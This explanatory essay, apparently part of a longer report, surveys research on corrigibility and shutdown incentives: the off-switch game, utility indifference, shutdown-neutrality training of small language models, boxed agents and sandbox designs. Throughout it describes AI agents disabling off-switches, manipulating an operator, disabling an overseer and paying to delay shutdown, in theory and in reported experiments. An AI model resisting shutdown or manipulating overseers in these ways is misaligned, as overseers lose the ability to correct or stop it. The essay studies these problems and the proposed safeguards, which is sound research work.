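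Low failure rates in these tests could also understate the risk. Biyani and colleagues measured only whether an agent obeys an order that has already arrived, so an agent that persuaded its operator not to send one would get a perfect score. They also tested only goals given in the agents' instructions. An agent that had acquired a different goal in training might resist more, and clearer instructions might not reduce that resistance.

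## Can the incentive to resist control be removed instead?

Researchers have proposed several ways to build an AI that has no reason to resist control, and most of them work in theory. Each depends on an assumption that may not hold in practice, such as that people rarely make mistakes, or that training gives the AI exactly the goals its designers intended. Experiments so far have used toy worlds and small language models, so none of these proposals can replace restrictions yet.

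Thorstad lists four conditions that *Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues, sets for such an AI. A *corrigible* agent tolerates or helps with attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes. An agent that only tolerates being switched off meets just the first condition.

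### An AI that is unsure what people want

The coffee robot disables its off-switch because it is certain that fetching coffee is what matters. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines what changes if a robot wants whatever a particular person wants but isn't sure what that is.

In their game, the robot has an action in mind that is worth U to the person. The person knows U and the robot doesn't. The robot can act at once and bypass the person, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also defer, which means proposing the action and waiting while the person either allows it or switches the robot off. If the person always judges correctly, the three choices are worth

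acting: 𝔼[U]  switching off: 0  deferring: 𝔼[max(U, 0)].

max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0 for every U, so deferring is never worse than the other two options.

Suppose the invoice agent aims only to benefit the company and has received an unusual invoice. It estimates a 60% chance that the invoice is genuine, in which case paying it is worth +10, and a 40% chance that it is fake, in which case paying it is worth −20. Paying at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If the agent first asks a clerk who can tell the difference, it pays only if the invoice is genuine, which has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. So the agent does best by leaving the clerk in control.

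This works because the clerk's decision carries information. If the off-switch were triggered at random, as by a power cut, waiting would be worth only a fraction of 𝔼[U], and the agent would do at least as well by acting or stopping on its own.

The result holds however confident the agent is, as long as the clerk never errs. Now suppose the clerk gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the invoice is genuine or fake. If the agent is 95% sure that the invoice is genuine, paying at once is worth 8.5 and deferring is worth

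0.95 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.05 × 20 × e = 9.5 − 10.5e.

Deferring is then worse once e exceeds about 0.095. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of confidence.

| Agent's confidence that the invoice is genuine | Best it can do without asking | Value of deferring | Error rate above which it stops deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 (it doesn't pay) | 6 − 14e | 43% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 − 10.5e | 9.5% |
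| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 − 10.01e | 0.2% |

An agent that learns more about the company's wishes will tend to become more confident, so it will tolerate fewer mistakes by the clerk. People sometimes want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a lone toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child an off-switch. The danger is that an agent may be very confident and wrong.

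They also worked out a case where people err mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring is

Δ = σ² 𝔼[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π is the probability that the person allows the action, and π′ is how fast that probability rises with U. C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is larger when the robot is uncertain and the person's decisions respond to what the action is worth. The second term is larger when the robot has a strong opinion and expects to be overruled. If Δ is negative, the robot acts without asking when μ is positive and switches itself off when μ is negative.

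Designers can't solve the problem by making an AI extremely unsure of everything. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it defer more readily but do less good, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from. Too much uncertainty therefore also limits usefulness, probably by a lot for today's agents, which can choose from a very large number of actions.

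The model also assumes that the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision about the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and only then decide whether to act.

### What if the AI doubts the answer?

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows how small the advantage of deferring can be. In its example, an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 40.5, because Alice would refuse only in the 10% of cases where she dislikes the hotel, and even then she dislikes it only mildly. Rob does better by booking without asking if there is more than about a 1.2% chance that her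 answer misrepresents what she wants.

Her answer could be misleading because of a bad phone line, or because she is lying to Rob or to herself. Designers could train Rob to assume that people always mean what they say, but Neth replies that an AI that understood human psychology so poorly would do badly at many of the jobs people want it for.

Neth accepts that Rob is right not to ask, given how likely the hotel is to please Alice, if Rob's initial beliefs about her are reasonable. But the off-switch game was attractive because an uncertain AI would let people correct it, so designers wouldn't have to specify its goal correctly. If answers can mislead, whether the AI defers depends on its initial beliefs about what people want, and those are presumably just as hard to specify. This seems to me a more serious problem than the exact error rate, because an AI with bad initial beliefs would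 ignore the corrections it most needed.

Neth also objects that an AI may not want the information. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case can rationally avoid evidence that might mislead it. So can an agent that isn't certain it will draw the right conclusions from what it learns, and any physical machine has some reason to be uncertain about this.

Even if the human never makes mistakes, an AI that knows things the human doesn't may still avoid being switched off. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that this sometimes happens even when both follow the best strategies. Suppose the invoice agent has read a contract that requires an odd-looking payment, but the clerk hasn't seen the contract. The clerk would reasonably refuse the payment if asked, so the agent serves the company better by paying without asking. Letting the two exchange messages never lowers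 their expected joint result, but the study found that a limited exchange can make the AI defer less often.

### Training an AI to ask

An AI can also learn to defer through rewards. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the AI chooses between acting alone and asking for oversight, and it learns to ask when the risk is high and to act alone when doing so is safe. The original off-switch game is a special case in which the human always responds to a request by permitting the action or shutting the AI down. Learning from rewards is easier to connect to the way developers train AI than built-in uncertainty is, but the AI then defers only as far as its rewards have made deferring worthwhile.

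*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (November 2026) describes a toy-world experiment in which an agent earned one reward for its own activity and another for caring for others, and could permanently disable an overseer who interrupted it. By the paper's calculation, disabling the overseer became advantageous once the reward for care fell below about 82% of the agent's own reward. In simulations where the agent's own reward was high, the agent frequently disabled the overseer in all five training runs of each version with stop orders, even though it had learned to care for others. In the versions that used correction instead, the rate rounded to zero.

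### An AI that doesn't mind being switched off

Soares and colleagues studied a different approach, *utility indifference*, which compensates the agent for being switched off. Suppose the invoice agent expects to score 10 if it keeps running and 0 if somebody presses the switch, which happens with probability q. Its expected score is 10(1 − q), so it gains by lowering q. If its designers change its goal so that being switched off also scores 10, the expected score becomes

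10(1 − q) + 10q = 10.

Since q no longer matters, the agent has no reason to prevent the switch from being pressed.

The compensation has to change with the value the agent expects from continuing. If it stayed fixed at 10 when the work was going badly and the agent expected only 7, the agent would gain 3 by getting itself switched off. Stuart Armstrong therefore proposed a correction that adjusts to the agent's expectation.

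An indifferent agent also has no reason to keep its off-switch working. It would disconnect the switch to save a second of work, worth perhaps 0.01 to its score, because its score doesn't otherwise depend on the switch. It doesn't resist being switched off, which is the first of the four conditions for corrigibility, but it won't repair a broken switch. It also plans as if nobody would ever press the switch, since its score is the same either way. Halfway through a payroll, for example, it would have no reason to keep a record of who had been paid in case somebody stopped it.

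Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that the best Soares and colleagues achieved was a robot indifferent between disabling its off-switch and switching itself off. Their own robot has a reason to preserve the switch, but only while it considers the person's judgement useful.

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) examines a related problem that arises during training. An agent that learns by trial and error may learn to avoid situations where people keep interrupting it. Suppose a finished payment run is worth 4 and sorting the mail is worth 3, and the clerk stops half of the payment runs before they achieve anything. A learning method that averages past results will value starting a payment run at 2, so the agent will prefer to sort mail, where nobody interrupts it.

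Some methods don't have this fault. *Q-learning* values each action by the best action that could follow it, whatever the agent actually did next. Finishing the run was the best thing to do after starting it, so Q-learning still values starting it at 4. Orseau and Armstrong showed that methods of this kind can learn the best behaviour as though nobody had interfered, provided the interruptions stay within certain limits. They also showed how to modify SARSA, a method that learns from the actions actually taken, to have the same property.

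Developers can therefore interrupt such an agent during training without teaching it to avoid interruption. The result doesn't cover an agent that already understands its off-switch and can plan around it. It also doesn't automatically apply to today's language models, because developers mostly train them with methods that learn from the actions the model actually took.

### Thornley's shutdown problem

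The philosopher Elliott Thornley stated the problem more precisely in *The shutdown problem* (2024). The task is to design an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves that agents meeting a few seemingly harmless conditions will often try to cause or prevent the press, even when they have to give something up to do so.

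The first of Thorstad's three theorems concerns an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, make a press less likely, or make one more likely. He assumes that the agent has consistent preferences, plans ahead, and cares only about what its actions lead to, not about whether it has tampered with the button. If the agent prefers what it expects when nobody presses the button, it will reliably try to prevent a press, and if it prefers what follows a press, it will try to cause one. It leaves the button alone only if it prefers neither.

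Thorstad objects that the theorem describes an agent nobody has yet asked to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than not, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an AI asked to shut down learns that people expect something bad to happen if it continues, and it may comply for that reason if it cares about their wishes. This is a fair reply if the AI does care, but Thornley's proposal is meant for an AI that may not.

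### An AI that won't pay to live longer

Thornley's solution is to train an agent that has no preference between being shut down earlier and later. When two courses of action end in shutdown after the same time, the agent prefers the one that serves its goals better, but when they end at different times, it chooses at random. It would still choose at random if one of those options gained a tiny bonus, whereas an indifferent agent, which values both options equally, would take the one with the bonus.

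In practice, an agent can seldom choose exactly when it will be shut down, but it can often change the odds. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, his agent will never give anything up to shift probability from one time of shutdown to another. The invented numbers below show the difference this makes.

| | Score if shut down early | Score if shut down late | Chance of late shutdown | Expected score |
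|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 10 | 20 | 50% | 15 |
| Talk the clerk out of pressing it | 9 | 19 | 90% | 18 |

An ordinary agent talks to the clerk because 18 is more than 15. Thornley's agent compares scores separately for each shutdown time. Talking to the clerk lowers the score by one point in both cases, so the agent doesn't do it. It behaves roughly like someone who is certain they can't change when they will die.

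To train this behaviour, developers put the agent in the same situation many times and pay it less for repeatedly choosing the same length of run. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, use small grids in which the agent collects coins. Each grid has a button that delays shutdown, so the agent can choose a short run or a long one. The reward for a coin of value c is

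λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) · c/m,

where i is the number of the current attempt, a is how often the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could collect in a run of this length. The constant λ lies between 0 and 1.

With the paper's settings of λ = 0.9 and 32 attempts, an agent that always picks the long run and collects everything earns about 15.9. An agent that tosses a coin to pick the length earns about 32.7 on average. Alternating between long and short would earn slightly more, but the agent can't remember its earlier choices, so choosing at random is its best option.

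### What the training experiments found

The first experiment, described in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, used very simple agents, which Cullen and colleagues say learned to navigate only a single grid. Cullen and colleagues instead tested neural networks on 200 grids that were not variants of any the networks had trained on. They scored each agent on *neutrality*, which measures how evenly it divides its choices between the available lengths:

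−Σ Pr(L = l) log₂ Pr(L = l).

With two lengths, an even split scores 1, a 90/10 split scores about 0.47, and always choosing the same length scores 0. A second score, *usefulness*, is the share of the available coins that an agent collected given the length it had chosen.

The agents scored about 0.75 on both measures. They scored 11% or 18% higher on usefulness than agents with ordinary training, depending on the training method. The ordinary agents did better on the grids they had trained on, so the researchers suspect that making random choices kept the other agents from memorising those grids.

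A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports results for two small language models, each trained on 2,048 written choices between good and bad options in short and long runs. The researchers then tested the models on 500 new choices of the same kind and 500 of a different kind, in which a model could delay shutdown by accepting a lower score at every length.

| | Probability of choosing the long run, before and after training | Probability of paying to delay shutdown, before and after |
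|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99.5% → 48.7% | 62.0% → 29.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.9% → 50.2% | 41.8% → 22.7% |

The right-hand column matters more, because the training contained no choices of that kind. After training, paying for a delay was the most likely answer to fewer than 1% of the questions, down from more than half. But products often pick a model's words partly at random, so a model can still give an answer that isn't its most likely one. With a 30% chance of paying each time, Qwen would pay for a delay at least once in ten independent choices about 97% of the time.

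In an earlier experiment with an even smaller model, the prompts said explicitly that the model could influence a human overseer. Training lowered the rate at which it did so from 91% to 47%. The training worked in the intended direction in both experiments, but neither final rate would be acceptable in an off-switch that people rely on.

### How useful, and how safe, is a neutral agent?

Thorstad's main complaint is that neutrality lowers performance. If a short run offers a coin worth 2 and a long run offers one worth 4, an ordinary agent takes the long run and collects 4, while a neutral agent chooses between them with equal probability and collects 3 on average. If the long run offers 100, the ordinary agent gets 100 and the neutral one averages 51. The usefulness score doesn't reflect this loss because it compares an agent only with others that chose the same run length.

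Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. They reply that Thornley's agent would choose at random only where it could fix with certainty how long it runs, and that elsewhere it would take the odds of shutdown as given and do the best it could. They haven't yet tested whether such an agent gets as much done, so Thorstad's objection remains open.

A safety weakness is that an agent may still resist shutdown when resisting doesn't lower its score. When the trained Qwen model could delay shutdown without lowering its score, it was close to indifferent. The Llama model was reluctant to delay even then, but it was also reluctant when a delay would have improved its score at every length, so it seems to have learned too broad a rule. An agent that never gives up anything to change the time of its shutdown also wouldn't give up anything to repair a broken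 off-switch, so it fails Soares's third condition, as an indifferent agent does.

A neutral agent might also build a second agent that isn't neutral. According to a reply in the discussion under the online version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, the design alone doesn't guarantee that this won't happen, but exact copies would be neutral too, and a neutral agent wouldn't give anything up to hide an attempt to build a non-neutral one, so people would probably notice it.

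The proposal also covers only shutdown. In the invoice example, getting the bank connection back is worth 6 to the agent whether the agent expects to run for a day or a year, so training it to be neutral about when it stops does not reduce that gain.

Neutrality is meant as a backup in case an AI's other goals turn out badly. It can only help if it is easier to train reliably than good goals are. Thornley thinks it is, because anyone can see how long a run lasted, whereas judging whether an AI did what people wanted is hard. This is plausible, but the researchers say they have not tested it yet.

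### Sealing the operator in with the AI

A restriction can also remove an incentive by changing what affects the agent's score. Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter proposed a boxed agent that works this way in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020). The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who gives it tasks and rewards its answers. It tries to maximise only its reward for the current episode. If the operator opens the door to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent can earn no more reward in it.

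During an episode, the agent therefore cannot affect anything outside the room. The operator may carry its answers into the world afterwards, but by then the episode's rewards are fixed. In a causal influence diagram, no path runs from the agent's answers through the outside world to its reward, so it gains nothing by taking over that world. This requires both the box and the short-sighted goal. Without the box, the agent could increase its reward by influencing people outside before the episode ended, while a boxed agent that cared about later episodes could use the operator to gain power for them.

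Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent eventually stops having any reason to seek power outside the room, and that it eventually does at least as well as a human mentor it learns from. The proof rests on several assumptions:

- The room really is sealed, so nothing the agent does can affect the outside world before the episode ends.
- The agent cares only about the current episode's reward.
- The correct explanation of how its rewards arise is among those it considers from the start.
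- Explanations that wrongly tie its reward to the outside world take more memory to compute than the correct one, so a penalty on memory use can rule them out.

The last assumption is that mistaken explanations of the reward always need more memory than the correct one. The agent might mistakenly conclude, for example, that its reward is whatever number a log file finally contains, including any changes somebody makes next week. It would then have a reason to influence next week's events, even though its designers meant its goal to end with the episode. The assumption is a guess about how the world works, and it is hard to check.

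The agent is also a theoretical ideal that would take far too much computing to build, and the proof covers only its eventual behavior, so it doesn't guarantee safety in the early episodes. The design still gives the agent a reason to manipulate the operator, who controls its rewards inside the room. It also suits only work that can leave the room as a finished answer, which rules out jobs such as dealing with suppliers all day.

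### A sandbox the AI is meant to escape

Conitzer, whose proposal gives an AI the main goal of being shut down, also uses a restriction to shape its incentives. The AI works inside two sandboxes. The outer one is as strong as possible, while the inner one is deliberately weak, so that any ability dangerous enough to worry people would also let the AI out of it. A button between the two shuts the AI down. A weak AI can't reach the button, so it pursues its second goal, helping people. If it becomes dangerously capable, it breaks out of the inner sandbox and switches itself off.

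For example, designers could set up a web page that triggers the shutdown when anyone visits it, and tell the AI about it. If the AI ever gained free access to the internet, it would visit the page. This AI would want to set off the alarm, whereas most alarms depend on people detecting something the AI may want to hide.

The designers have to think of every dangerous ability and design the inner sandbox so that each one opens it. They also have to word the goal so that the AI doesn't shut itself down destructively, or first spend months making sure that nobody can ever restart it. Conitzer also worries that a company might respond to a shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox and restarting the AI, and if it did this often enough, the protection would be gone. A society that depended on such an AI might also lose it without warning when it found the way out.

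### A system without goals of its own

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues go further and propose building powerful AI that isn't an agent. A system that prefers no outcome over any other has no reason to seek control. Their paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a *Scientist AI* meant to explain the world without trying to change it or to please the people who ask. One part forms theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each possible answer.

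Bengio and colleagues take up Karnofsky's idea of a tool and pay more attention to how it might go wrong. Training a language model to imitate people or win their approval may give it goals by accident, so they want to avoid that kind of training. They also want the system to keep considering several theories when the evidence fits more than one, so that it doesn't give a single confident answer that is wrong.

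The main difficulty is that predictions can easily be turned into actions. Somebody could ask the system which payment would most increase profits, have a short program make that payment, and repeat this all day. The combination would be an agent, and by Gwern's argument, competition gives companies a reason to build it. Designing a system without goals also does not guarantee that it will have none after training, because a large network that learns to predict well might acquire goals that nobody intended.

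Bengio and colleagues suggest using the Scientist AI to guard other AIs. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action would cause harm, and blocks the action if the estimate is above some limit. With a limit of 1%, it would stop the invoice agent from paying an invoice with a 40% chance of being fake. But a thousand payments that each had a 0.9% chance of being fake would all go through, and about nine of them would be fake. To catch this, the guard would also have to judge whole sequences of actions.

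### Do these proposals make restrictions unnecessary?

Several of these proposals are partly restrictions themselves. Cohen's agent needs a sealed room, Conitzer's needs two sandboxes, and a Scientist AI used as a guard limits the actions another agent can take. The off-switch game also assumes that the off-switch works and that a person can use it in time.

An agent with no incentive to resist being switched off can still mistake a fake invoice for a real one and pay it before anyone reaches the switch, so the company would still need the rule at the bank.

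Nobody seems to have shown that any of these designs works in a frontier model. The largest models in the neutrality experiments had about eight billion adjustable numbers, small by current standards, and they answered written questions about shutdown rather than choosing whether to accept one during a long job. Cullen and colleagues plan tests in more realistic settings, such as operating a computer. Even good results there would leave some doubt, because a model may learn how to answer questions about shutdown without changing how it behaves when it would lose something by being shut down.

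Still, training that only partly succeeds can be useful alongside a restriction. Suppose training lowers the number of attempts to get past a limit from 62 in 100 opportunities to 30 (Qwen's rates, used only for illustration), and the limit stops nine out of ten attempts. Then about three attempts succeed instead of six. To achieve the same result without the training, the limit would have to let through about 5% of attempts instead of 10%.

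The combination could also ease a problem with tight limits, which give an agent more to gain by removing them. If training had reliably removed the agent's interest in escaping its limits, the company could restrict the invoice agent to reading and sorting without giving it a stronger reason to try to influence the clerk. None of the experiments has tested this, because they measured how models respond to being shut down, not to losing a bank connection.
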